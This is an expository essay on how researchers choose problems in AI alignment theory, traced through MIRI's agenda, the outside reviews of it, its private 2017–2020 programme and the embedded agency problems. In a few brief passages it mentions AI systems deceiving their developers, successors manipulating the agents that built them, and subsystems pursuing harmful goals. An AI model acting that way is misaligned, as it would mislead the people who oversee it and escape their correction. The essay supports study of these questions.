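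Open Philanthropy reported that reviewers found the work as a whole "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar a notable exception. It compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on its agenda and, more tentatively, that the agenda could do little, compared with other research, to reduce the risks of AI. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

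### Difficulty and intuition

MIRI had expected a lukewarm response. Before the review, Nate Soares gave a 60% chance that an external reviewer would rate "Inductive Coherence" as "meh", with 20% each for "good" and "bad". He thought most reviewers would say that the mathematics was correct but perhaps not hard, and that they did not quite understand the problem. He gave the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar only a 10% chance of a "good", but an outsider received it better than he expected.

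MIRI had also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that is right, the poor reviews are weak evidence against MIRI's work, but outsiders also could not have told from the papers whether MIRI was making progress.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave one reason for this before the review. He expected the ideas that eventually make AI safe to have very simple cores, so any reviewer who had not spent years on the problem would feel they could have thought of them. On this view, a difficult proof is a sign that MIRI is still "flailing around", so it is a mistake to judge a result by how hard it was to obtain. Yudkowsky may well be right, but unimportant ideas can also look simple, and he offered no way to tell the two apart at the time.

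After the reviews, Soares (2016) explained how MIRI chose its problems in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. Its researchers imagined trying to design an aligned AI system with a computer the size of Jupiter and looked for obstacles they could not overcome even in principle. The huge computer removes practical limits on speed and memory, so any difficulty that remains must come from not knowing what to compute. Soares compared this approach to tugging on loose threads to see where they lead, and said the researchers did not usually work backwards from an imagined disaster.

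Anyone can try this exercise, but it doesn't show which of the obstacles to study. In 2016 Soares, MIRI's director, wrote that this choice was "very much a question of mathematical intuition" and that the reasoning behind such intuitions was very hard to transfer. He hoped that a record of problems solved, or not solved, would eventually let other people judge the intuitions.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, after considering about $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI (2016) called the grant its largest to date. Open Philanthropy wanted to recognize MIRI's early work in describing the alignment problem and was unsure of its own verdict on the research. Christiano had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the alignment problem more deeply.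 He had also worked with MIRI's researchers, so he may simply have come to share some of their taste.

### Dewey's assessment

Dewey (2017) gave his own view of "highly reliable agent design" (HRAD), the core of MIRI's theory, in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. He described HRAD as an attempt to give complete and principled accounts of basic aspects of reasoning and decision-making. He and his colleagues had spent over 100 hours trying to write detailed arguments for the work, partly in conversation with MIRI. These arguments persuaded few of them and did not seem to capture MIRI's views well, so Dewey used a simpler argument instead.

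The argument, like the one Soares made in 2018, is that designers need to understand an advanced AI system before they build it. Otherwise they will probably make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic if people can no longer intervene. Dewey saw this as a case for basic science, which he thought had an outstanding record.

Dewey agreed with much of this. He also agreed with most, and maybe all, of MIRI's complaints about existing theories of ideal reasoning, such as AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that would need unlimited computing power. He recognized the confusions MIRI wanted to resolve, but doubted that resolving them in MIRI's way would help anyone align a real system.

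His main doubt was whether HRAD would apply to the first advanced AI systems. He had found no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he considered this a much weaker argument than MIRI's. He also thought practical systems might not be able to approximate the ideal without losing the properties that made it attractive.

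The lack of support among AI researchers also counted against HRAD. Dewey expected a reasonable number of outside researchers to recognize good basic science of AI "even if its aesthetic is fairly different" from what they were used to. If he is right, people can learn to recognize deconfusion through general research experience, without years of working with MIRI, and the unenthusiastic reviews are evidence against HRAD.

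Dewey considered whether poor communication could explain the reviews instead. MIRI wrote about its work very differently from most academics, but the reviewers had generally described the papers accurately, and some had been impressed. Researchers elsewhere had also taken up other topics MIRI proposed, such as corrigibility (designing AI systems that let people correct them), so they were evidently willing to listen when MIRI raised something they found promising.

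Dewey then gave a counterexample from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work there was a very significant step forward for philosophy, based mostly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had examined it seriously and on the absence of good objections. Few professional philosophers had become advocates of it, however, which he attributed to social dynamics and poor communication. The same could have happened to HRAD among AI researchers, but Dewey thought this less likely because he knew of no comparable group of AI researchers who had studied HRAD closely and been convinced.

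Dewey put about a 20% chance on mature HRAD research significantly helping people build aligned AI if they did relatively little other alignment research. He lowered this to around 10% after accounting for other research. He favoured an alternative that drew on Christiano's writing, in which developers would train an AI system to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or that people approve of. Christiano argued that a roughly correct model of human wishes would be enough to lead the system to ask its users what to do and not to manipulate them, and that this would keep it on course while it learned more.

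Dewey took MIRI's confidence seriously, so he did not go lower. Its researchers were thoughtful and had a good record on the risks of AI, and he thought it would be a mistake to give their view only about a 1% chance of being closer to the truth. He thought funders should support enough HRAD research to find out whether it was more important than it looked, and that MIRI was already about the right size for this. A newcomer who did not share MIRI's view could make a similar bet on its judgment, but would first need reasons to trust those particular researchers.

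### Soares's reply

Soares commented on Dewey's post, calling it a solid summary. He said that many mistakes that seem small early in a design could make the finished system extremely difficult to align. As an example, he said the designers of the C programming language chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of each piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this was still a major source of security flaws decades later. He thought the more likely result of most serious flaws was a system that didn't work or was obviously misaligned, and that a careful team couldn't fix. He did not expect most of these flaws to cause a catastrophe.

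Soares also disagreed that AIXI showed how little theory could contribute. He thought its influence was limited because it combined ideas the field was already using. He considered Bayesian probability theory a better precedent, since it helps people justify and understand machine learning methods, and he hoped a theory of logical uncertainty would be useful in a similar way.

When the discussion turned to which failures a given HRAD topic would prevent, Soares answered that there was usually no simple relationship between an open problem and a particular failure. MIRI expected better understanding to help "in a gestalt way" with many failures, such as AI systems deceiving their developers. This is a reasonable defence of basic science, but it makes the choice of problems harder for outsiders to follow. If a problem need not correspond to a particular failure, they have no obvious way to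 compare it with another that seems equally fundamental.

One commenter questioned the choice of judges because all four of the funder's advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it, and so might share a blind spot. Another replied that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had first pursued its approach and then moved towards machine learning. Both points seem fair. David Hume's advice to trust the good judges is hard to apply when the possible judges disagree and each group learned its taste from a different kind of research.

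### A favourable review of logical induction

Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Open Philanthropy had become less worried that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, because it had since made several others in the field. It had also received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety. The machine learning community and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers considered this researcher outstanding. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had found nobody of comparable standing who was so excited about MIRI's technical work.

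The review partly supplied what Dewey had found lacking when he compared HRAD with decision theory: an expert in the relevant field who had examined the work and been impressed. It also suggests that someone outside MIRI could recognize MIRI's best result once it was finished. But it was one review, and the funder didn't name the reviewer or give reasons for the enthusiasm. The reviewer may have admired the mathematics without thinking that it would help align AI. The funder remained skeptical after weighing its advisers' views. It was now more confident only that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

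### Is there a precise theory of agency?

Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of what the theory was for. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) separated four arguments that people often confused.

The least ambitious argument for MIRI's research, incidental utility, is only that the research improves understanding of something relevant to AI safety, not that it matters more than other research. The decision theorist Wei Dai made this kind of argument for decision theory, which he said could help people understand failures caused by flawed decision procedures. The more ambitious deconfusion argument is that there is no hope of aligning advanced AI while people remain so confused about minds and agency. Yudkowsky compared such an attempt to trying to reach the Moon without having invented calculus. On this view, the research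 could succeed without producing a precise theory, as long as it left people much less confused.

Two further arguments do require a precise theory. The first, precise specification, is that researchers would find a theory of rational agency exact enough to build an aligned AI system from the ground up. The second, prediction, is that the theory would also let them predict roughly how any advanced AI system will act, including one whose internal workings nobody understands.

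Rice and Manheim express the difference in logical notation, where P(x) means that people can understand and predict the behaviour of an AI system x in a satisfying way. Precise specification needs a theory that makes P(x) true for at least one advanced system, written ∃x P(x). Prediction needs a theory that makes P(x) true for every advanced system, written ∀x P(x), which is much harder because the theorist does not get to choose the system.

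Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build at least two more levels of theory or application on it. Economists, for example, have tried to derive how markets work from the preferences of individuals, and then use that to explain inflation and recessions. An imprecise theory is more like an analogy, which may be useful for one purpose but is too unreliable to build on.

The safety researcher Rohin Shah thinks that MIRI's theories will always be imprecise in this sense, and that an imprecise theory is too many steps away from a working AI system to help align it. If he is right, the deconfusion argument fails along with the two more ambitious ones. Christiano expects the details of good reasoning to be messy, so he doubts that a precise theory exists. Dewey objects that even a correct and precise theory might take too many resources to apply.

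MIRI's staff mostly argued for deconfusion, although Abram Demski thought it possible to build agents from the ground up. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued for prediction, but John Wentworth, a safety researcher outside MIRI, did. Dewey and Soares may therefore have been partly talking past each other. Dewey looked for axioms that had solved problems in real systems, whereas Soares mainly hoped that better concepts would help designers avoid mistakes.

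The underlying question is whether intelligence has a simple theory. The AI researcher Richard Ngo named this dispute "realism about rationality" in September 2018, according to Rice's wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*. Ngo asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in a short equation and prove things about it. Biologists rely heavily on the idea of fitness, but they cannot calculate an organism's fitness from a few basic traits, because it depends on the whole organism and its surroundings. Ngo leaned towards fitness. According to the wiki page, people also disagree about what the dispute is about.

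The answer affects when a researcher should stop trying to make an idea more exact. If intelligence is like momentum, a definition of agency is precise enough when people can prove things from it and build further theory on it. Any remaining vagueness means the work is unfinished. A theorem like logical induction, which describes a reasoner with unlimited time, can then be a good start, just as physicists begin with frictionless surfaces.

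If intelligence is more like fitness, a researcher who insists on a short equation may spend years refining a definition that leaves out most of what matters. A definition would be precise enough if it kept people from talking nonsense about the AI systems they work with. The adviser who preferred the work on Q-learning applied a similar standard.

Someone can pursue deconfusion without taking the realist side. Demski wrote in 2018, in a passage that Rice and Manheim reproduce, that he did not think there was a "true rationality out there in the world". He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused, and he thought AI safety was fairly hopeless while people remained so confused. A newcomer therefore need not settle the whole dispute before choosing a problem, but does need some idea of how exact a useful answer would be.

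### The dispute now that AI consists of neural networks

The most capable AI systems today are trained neural networks. Their developers choose the data and the training method but do not specify how the finished network should reason. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) says that AI companies have come much closer to artificial general intelligence without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. This supports Dewey's first doubt, because much of his confidence that HRAD might apply came from the possibility that advanced AI would look little like the machine learning of 2017.

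It also makes precise specification less practical, since someone would have to build a competitive AI system in a completely different way. But it does not show that a theory is unnecessary, because engineers may be able to build something that works without understanding it well enough to align it.

Ngo has since moved close to the view he doubted in 2018. He now thinks that "the principles of agency are scale-free", and that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can therefore improve technical work on alignment. In 2026 he argued that both MIRI and Christiano had treated an understanding of intelligence as useful mainly for building aligned AI from scratch. In his view, developers could instead create a neural network without understanding intelligence, and later use an understanding of intelligence to align the network. He says he is excited about agent foundations for this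 purpose.

This is more demanding than precise specification, because the theory has to fit systems that somebody else has built, but less demanding than full prediction, because it only has to cover the kinds of network that people actually train. Ngo's change of mind shows that the success of neural networks has not made everyone more skeptical, though it does not show that anyone will find such a theory.

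Dewey's lower figure of 10% also depended on his preferred alternative, learning to reason from humans. He wrote in 2017 that significant problems with that approach would make him more optimistic about HRAD. Companies later trained language models with human feedback, but Ngo argues that the engineering quickly diverged from the theoretical proposals that were supposed to make it safe, and that it differed very little from what someone trying only to make AI more capable would have done. If he is right, the wide use of human feedback does not show that Dewey's alternative succeeded.

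Trained networks offer a kind of evidence that Dewey wanted in 2017, when he said that attempts to apply HRAD to real AI systems would be very informative. One suggestion in the discussion under his post was to start with the Go program AlphaGo, which has to estimate who will win from a position without working through every line of play. This is a case of logical uncertainty, so a theory of logical uncertainty might show how the program could fail. Researchers can now try such ideas on far more capable systems. A newcomer who found that a definition of agency correctly predicted such a failure would have evidence that people with very different research tastes could check. A failed prediction would be harder to interpret, because the deconfusion argument never included a claim that the research would produce predictions of this kind.

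## MIRI's undisclosed research programme, 2017–2020

In 2017, while outsiders were still judging its older theory, MIRI began a research programme devised by its most senior people. They chose the problems, hired the staff, kept most of the results private and judged the programme's progress themselves. If experience with deconfusion teaches people to choose good problems, this programme should have benefited from it. In a December 2020 update (MIRI 2020), Nate Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed".

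### What MIRI set out to build

The programme grew out of separate ideas by Benya Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares. Fallenstein had started a forerunner around 2015, when nobody at MIRI knew whether her intuitions would pan out. MIRI (2017) planned to hire about ten researchers over two years, most of them software engineers, and expected its annual budget to rise from $1.9 million to $3.5 million by 2019. It ended up spending around $6 million that year.

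Soares made only the broad themes public. The most ambitious was to find new foundations for optimization. Developers normally train neural networks by gradient descent, in which a program measures how wrong the network's answers are, adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The finished network may work very well, but nobody chose the numbers and it is hard to tell what they do. MIRI wanted a method that would apply about as widely as gradient descent but would be transparent and possible to align from the start. It didn't have to be fast or efficient, and Soares said it would not be used for tasks like sorting cat pictures any time soon.

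MIRI also looked for parts of thinking that it could make transparent without going back to the hand-written rules and symbols of early AI. It wanted to turn some alignment problems into running code, choosing deeper problems than any previously coded. Among other things, Soares hoped the work would help show whether there is a loophole-free way to limit how much optimization happens inside an optimizer. In his earlier example, evolution had no such limit and produced brains with goals of their own.

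MIRI wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language whose compiler checks that every part of a program receives and returns the right kind of data. The researchers often thought about their code in terms of type theory, the mathematics behind such checks. Soares told applicants that they would get clear feedback, such as whether their code type-checked or they had a proof.

The confusion Soares had admitted to about the words "optimization" and "aiming" motivated the programme. He described it as a new angle on the problem MIRI had always worked on, and said that anyone unimpressed by logical induction would probably not like the new work either.

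### "Its own guideposts"

Soares believed this research was easier to steer than MIRI's older theory because it seemed to "give out its own guideposts", meaning that researchers could tell from the work itself what to do next. MIRI therefore no longer needed hires whose research taste matched its own extremely closely, and it thought good engineers from many backgrounds could now speed up its research. Before, it had only known how to make use of an unusual kind of mathematician.

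He was confident partly because lines of research kept leading to new ones that felt exciting, and strands that had looked unrelated turned out to be connected. While working mainly on the new programme, he also stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which asks how an agent can trust successors like itself. He wrote that, having seen this pattern, he and his colleagues did not expect the research to die out soon.

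The tiling result is the best of this evidence, because MIRI had published the problem years earlier and had not designed it to suit the new approach. The exciting new lines of research are weaker evidence, because a mistaken approach can also keep producing interesting questions that its researchers will probably enjoy.

The guideposts were of little use to a newcomer outside MIRI. Soares asked for no research experience, but anyone who wanted to work on the most exciting projects had to move to Berkeley. According to MIRI (2019), new staff and people on trial typically came from its four-and-a-half-day workshops on AI risk for computer scientists. It expected to have nine new research staff by early 2020, bringing the team to 20. Recruits could judge the people and the general outlook before joining, but could hardly have compared the technical problem with others.

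### Private by default

Under the policy Soares announced in 2018, MIRI kept results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit. MIRI had been moving toward this policy since early 2017, though it still published some of its other research.

MIRI adopted the policy partly because a clearer understanding of optimization might help people build more powerful AI before anyone could align it. Soares illustrated this risk by comparing interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic keeps an upper and a lower bound on every number in a calculation, so that the user knows how large the rounding error could be. It makes calculations safer but no faster, and Soares thought MIRI should publish its insights widely if they were like this. Probability theory was central to how people discovered machine learning,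 even though it does not recognize cats in pictures by itself. Soares thought it very difficult to tell in advance which sort of insight MIRI would have.

Researchers, including Soares, reported that the worry also made them flinch away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. They said they could think more freely and brainstorm more widely when MIRI set up retreats and rooms where everyone knew that ideas would stay private. Soares also thought that explaining half-formed ideas took time from research, and that few people outside MIRI wanted them.

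Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess researchers, would get less feedback from scientists elsewhere, and would give donors less information. The policy later also made it harder for him to mentor junior researchers. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) reported that the organisation had raised $601,120 against a goal of $1 million. Several donors had said that they disagreed with the policy or lacked the information to compare MIRI with other causes. MIRI listed other possible reasons for the shortfall, including lower cryptocurrency prices and changes in US tax law, and did not know how much each had mattered.

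The policy also prevented the before-and-after comparison that made logical induction a useful example. Outsiders have only MIRI's account of what was confusing when the 2017 programme began and what became clearer.

### From steady progress to failure

In December 2019 Soares reported that progress had been slower than expected but steady, and described "steadily feeling less confused each week than the week before". He and his colleagues would work on a difficulty for hours, realize that they had been thinking about it wrongly, and come away understanding it much better. For example, they might notice that order theory, the mathematics of ranking and comparing things, was the right tool for three apparently different problems. Frameworks that had seemed separate would then turn out to be the same, and become simpler.

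He was nevertheless disappointed. He had expected more exciting results by then, and felt he had spent too much of the time clearing up his own confusion and strengthening his frameworks. He still expected such results "reasonably soon".

They did not arrive, and a year later Soares explained that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to keep their main efforts on it. This was partly because they thought the field was working to a deadline and would do better to abandon work that was going too slowly. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that the institute was scaling back the research and looking for other approaches. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved on to different experiments.

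The 2019 report describes success by the standard of deconfusion that Soares had explained in 2018, since he felt less confused every week. Perhaps the confusions he resolved were real but were not the ones blocking alignment. Or the feeling of clarity may have been misleading, as a theory can become neater without becoming more accurate. Outsiders cannot tell which, because nothing was published.

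Either way, MIRI was using a second standard alongside deconfusion. Soares wanted clearer thinking to lead to results on the main obstacles to alignment, and in time to matter. A newcomer who took the 2018 statement at face value and judged projects only by how much they reduced confusion might have continued this programme.

### What anyone could learn from it

Soares did not know why the project had failed. He named three possibilities: MIRI had carried it out badly, the subject was inherently too difficult, or the underlying theory was flawed.

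The lesson for choosing problems depends on which of these explanations is true. If MIRI carried the work out badly, its researchers may have picked a good problem, and a better team should try again. If the subject was too hard, they may have been right about what mattered but wrong about what they could do in a few years, so the next person should look for a smaller problem or one that has to be solved first. Only a flaw in the theory would count directly against the intuitions that led them to it. Someone who can't tell which explanation is true might give up a sound intuition or keep a bad one.

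Outsiders are less able to judge the programme because they cannot examine its code or abandoned ideas. Its failure could have been among the most instructive in the field, since its researchers had thought about these questions for longer than almost anyone. A newcomer can learn from it only that senior researchers sometimes spend years on a direction and then drop it, which is useful to know but would not help in choosing the next direction.

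Several points count in MIRI's favour. Most people who try hard problems fail, and Soares had called this "blue sky" research from the start and said that years could pass between sizeable results. Several people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory after the project failed. There may also be partial results that nobody outside MIRI has seen, so the public record probably understates what the programme achieved. MIRI also announced the failure, though it could easily have kept quiet because so few people could see into the project.

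MIRI also did some research publicly. In 2020 it highlighted Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, in which the boundary between an agent and its surroundings depends on how one divides up a situation. It also highlighted infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, which models reasoners who may not have considered any hypothesis that matches their world. MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole, so readers can't infer much about the private research from the quality or quantity of the public work.

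One failure at a very difficult task is weak evidence of bad judgment. But the points in MIRI's defence would apply equally to a group with bad judgment, so they give an outsider no way to tell whether MIRI's judgment was good.

### MIRI after 2020

At the end of 2020 MIRI was considering several plans, including housing a range of research approaches or committing to a completely new one. It remained pessimistic about most of the alternatives other groups had proposed. By early 2024 its leaders had put policy and communications ahead of research. They thought technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time, and the public and policymakers had been more receptive to warnings about AI than the leaders had expected. At the end of that year, MIRI (2024) described the new strategy and the teams it was setting up to carry it out.

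MIRI's technical research in 2026 is mostly about how governments could stop the development of dangerous AI. Its research page, as saved by the Longterm Wiki in March 2026, lists technical governance as the current focus. The technical governance team's agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. The team favours building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI projects internationally, and then using it for a coordinated halt. The research includes questions a newcomer could choose to work on, but they are not attempts at deconfusion in MIRI's 2018 sense.

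### Forecasting their own progress

MIRI did publish one kind of evidence about its researchers' judgment. For several years it predicted its progress in each area of its public research and later scored the results. The scale ran from 1 ("limited" progress) to 5 ("sizable"), and the score depended mainly on the year's most important results. Soares made the forecasts for 2015 to 2017, and he and Garrabrant did the scoring. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) gives the figures below under the areas' original names. "Naturalized induction" is how an agent that is part of the world can learn about that world, and "Vingean reflection" is reasoning about agents smarter than oneself.

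| Research area | 2015 forecast / score | 2016 forecast / score | 2017 forecast / score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 3 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 2 / 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 / 3 | 1 / 4 | 1 / 4 |
| Error tolerance | 3 / 1 | 3 / 1 | 1 / 2 |
| Value specification | 1 / 1 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 1 |

Eight of the fifteen forecasts were exactly right, and two more were off by one point. That looks respectable, although three of the exact forecasts were the same score of 3 for decision theory, repeated each year. The other five were off by two or three points. In 2016 Soares expected modest progress on error tolerance and very little on Vingean reflection, and the opposite happened. He underestimated progress on Vingean reflection again the next year, when MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) reported significant progress on the tiling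 problem.

Garrabrant later grouped several areas under the name "robust delegation". For that group, the 2016 forecast was 3 and the score was 4. As MIRI pointed out, these figures hide several misses because the misses were in opposite directions. (MIRI's review of 2017 also gives the 2016 forecast for logical uncertainty and related problems as 3, probably by mistake, since the research plans give 5 under both the old and new groupings.) For 2018, Garrabrant predicted modest progress on decision theory and on models of a world that contains the agent, and slightly less in the other areas.

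Few research groups publish scored forecasts of their own progress. Such forecasts are relevant to choosing problems because researchers need some idea of where progress is likely. In MIRI's case, experienced researchers were sometimes badly wrong about which of their own topics would advance. But the forecasters also judged the results, so the scores measure how well they predicted their own later opinion of the work. MIRI also left out research it did not expect to make public soon, which would have excluded most of the new programme.

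### When experts can trust their intuition

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when a professional's intuition deserves trust. They started from opposite positions. Klein had studied commanders of firefighting companies, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined how it would go and acted on it, often very successfully. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He was sure he could tell who would do well, and remained sure after the statistics showed that the assessments were almost worthless.

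They agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, even if the expert cannot name them, and the expert must be able to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they could not explain how. Researchers questioned the nurses about particular cases, worked out many of the cues and used them to train new nurses. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to pass on tacit knowledge, but it depended on blood tests that eventually showed who had been right.

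Kahneman and Klein also describe "fractionated expertise", which is real skill at some parts of a job and none at others. This may best describe MIRI's position. Their list of professions with genuine expertise, taken from an earlier review, includes mathematicians and physicists. A mathematician tries many arguments and soon finds out which ones fail, and a Haskell programmer gets feedback from the compiler within seconds or minutes. MIRI's staff could therefore have had excellent intuitions about whether a proof would work or a program would fit together, without similarly good intuitions about whether a given concept would help anyone align an AI system. Feedback on that might take decades, and a researcher who sees a sizeable result only every few years won't see many in a career.

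This suggests a less flattering explanation of the guideposts. The new work may have felt easier to steer because writing code gave frequent feedback, though most of that feedback was about individual steps rather than the overall direction. Kahneman and Klein warn that people's confidence often depends on how consistent their information is, not on how good it is. Confidence is therefore likely to rise when separate frameworks merge and become simpler, whether or not the frameworks are correct. The warning also applies to the growing coherence that Michael Polanyi trusted to guide discoverers.

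They do suggest one safeguard, Klein's "premortem". Before starting a project, the team imagines that it has ended in disaster, and everyone takes two minutes to write down why. A theory group could also write down what each kind of failure would look like after a year. MIRI may have done something similar in private. If it had written down in 2017 what would count against the theory rather than the execution, Soares might have found it easier in 2020 to tell which had failed.

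### Measuring research taste

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides an example of a regular environment with quick feedback in AI research. It tested how well people and AI models choose experiments, using eight open-ended tasks typical of AI development, such as choosing training data for a language model. To separate judgment from programming skill, participants only described experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing time on one specialized chip.

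Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. They then measured taste by how much computing time a participant needed. A model that needs 20 hours to match the score the best expert reached in 40 has a "compute multiplier" of 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

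People can measure at least one part of research taste, and a machine can exceed good human researchers at it. This counts against treating taste as mysterious. The measurement is possible because everyone works on the same problem and pursues the same score. The score usually takes under ten minutes to compute, so participants can learn from one experiment before they design the next.

But Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, and they say that their test leaves out deciding which problems are worth solving. Parv Mahajan and colleagues, in *TastyBench* (2025), call that ability strategic taste and distinguish it from tactical taste, which is needed to solve a problem once it has been chosen. MIRI's question was about strategic taste. The models also didn't need new concepts to do well. When Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, it found none with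 a component that was entirely new to the literature. Deconfusion often consists of supplying such a component, as Cantor did for infinity.

Jaffe and Sherburn's most relevant result comes from a variation on four of the tasks. They told the models that a score existed but not how it was calculated, and withheld the data for checking progress. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0, an earlier model, and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, but both suggest that choosing well is harder when one has to guess what counts as success. Jaffe and Sherburn still had a score with which to compare the results afterwards, whereas nobody has one for deconfusion. To claim that one researcher had become less confused about optimization in half the time, one would first need a way to measure that confusion, and finding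 it would be a large part of the research.

Judges could instead compare proposals directly, before anyone does the work. In August 2026, Anthropic did this with TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of proposals for empirical AI safety research, each labelled with the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimated that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. A similar test could be built for theoretical problems, and a newcomer could use it to see how closely their taste matched that of MIRI's senior staff. A high score would not guarantee that the newcomer chose well, however, because the programme that senior staff favoured in 2017 was one that MIRI gave up three years later.

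## Embedded agency: choosing from a published list of confusions

While MIRI kept its new programme private, two of its researchers, Demski and Garrabrant, published a long list of open questions that anyone could work on. *Embedded Agency* (2018) describes what nobody yet understands about agents that are part of the world they reason about. Newcomers who take a problem from such a list can leave the hardest choice, which problems to work on, to people with more experience.

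Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant used deconfusion as their criterion for choosing the embedded agency problems. They say their list overlaps with MIRI's 2014 agenda because both came from asking which aspects of real-world optimization seemed most conceptually confusing. The 2014 agenda presented its topics as things people needed to understand to align AI, while Demski and Garrabrant present theirs as parts of one central mystery about agents. They think curiosity makes researchers more willing to recheck their assumptions, while people who are anxious to be useful tend to rely on the premises they have, even shaky ones.

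### An agent inside its world

Demski and Garrabrant begin with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about his own brain, because it isn't in the game. He only has to find the button presses that lead to the highest score.

AIXI, the idealized agent that Dewey and Soares argued about, works in much the same way. It considers every environment a computer program could produce and gives shorter programs more weight. It discards the programs that don't fit what it has observed, then takes the action with the highest expected reward across the rest. No computer could run AIXI, so it can't be part of any world it considers. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic" because they act on the world from outside.

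Emmy is an embedded agent, as people and computers are. She has no screen or controller marking where she ends and the world begins. She is smaller than the world, so she can't store an exact model of it. She can think about and change herself. She is made of the same stuff as everything else, so her parts can break or work against her. Demski and Garrabrant use these complications to divide the subject into four areas, though they warn that the four are heavily entangled.

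Decision theory is about how Emmy should choose. Alexei can treat the game as a function and look for the best input, but Emmy's choice is another fact about the world that contains her. Other agents may also be able to predict it. In one example, Alice draws a card that is either high or low and may show it to Bob, who reasons well about her. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Showing a low card costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar on every high card and 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, she loses only 25 cents. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, gets this right because under it Alice does whatever she would have committed to before seeing the card. However, it requires her to have foreseen every possible situation, which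 an agent smaller than its world can't do.

Work on embedded world-models is about how Emmy can represent a world that doesn't fit in her head. Bayesian reasoning usually assumes that the truth is among the starting hypotheses, but Emmy can't hold even one complete hypothesis about the world. Her beliefs can also change what they describe. For example, a map of an unfinished road can't be accurate if the builders will see it and deliberately build something else. Logical uncertainty is also part of this area.

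Robust delegation concerns an agent that builds a more intelligent successor, or becomes one by improving itself. The first agent decides what to build, but the successor may misunderstand that agent's goals or be able to manipulate it. Vingean reflection and corrigibility are both part of this problem.

Subsystem alignment concerns conflicts inside a single agent. An agent whose goal is to save the world might create a helper whose only goal is to make money, and the helper might propose plans that make money but wreck the world. An agent can also create such a helper by accident if it searches through a large enough set of programs. Testing won't reliably catch the harmful ones. Suppose a program should only ever print 1, and printing 0 would be a catastrophe. To be certain from observation alone that an arbitrary program is safe, one would have to watch it for a time that grows faster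 than any computable function of the program's length.

### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant's simplest puzzle comes from decision theory. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should take the $10, but they describe a reasonable-looking program that takes the $5.

The program has access to its own code and the code of its world, which pays out the value of whichever bill the program takes. Before acting, it spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5 I get x dollars, and if I take the $10 I get y dollars". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

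Let P be the sentence "If I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing." Suppose P has a proof. With enough time, the program will find it and take the $5. The first half of P is then true because the program gets $5. The second half is also true, because the program doesn't take the $10, and in standard logic an "if–then" sentence is true whenever its "if" part is false. So if P has a proof, P is true.

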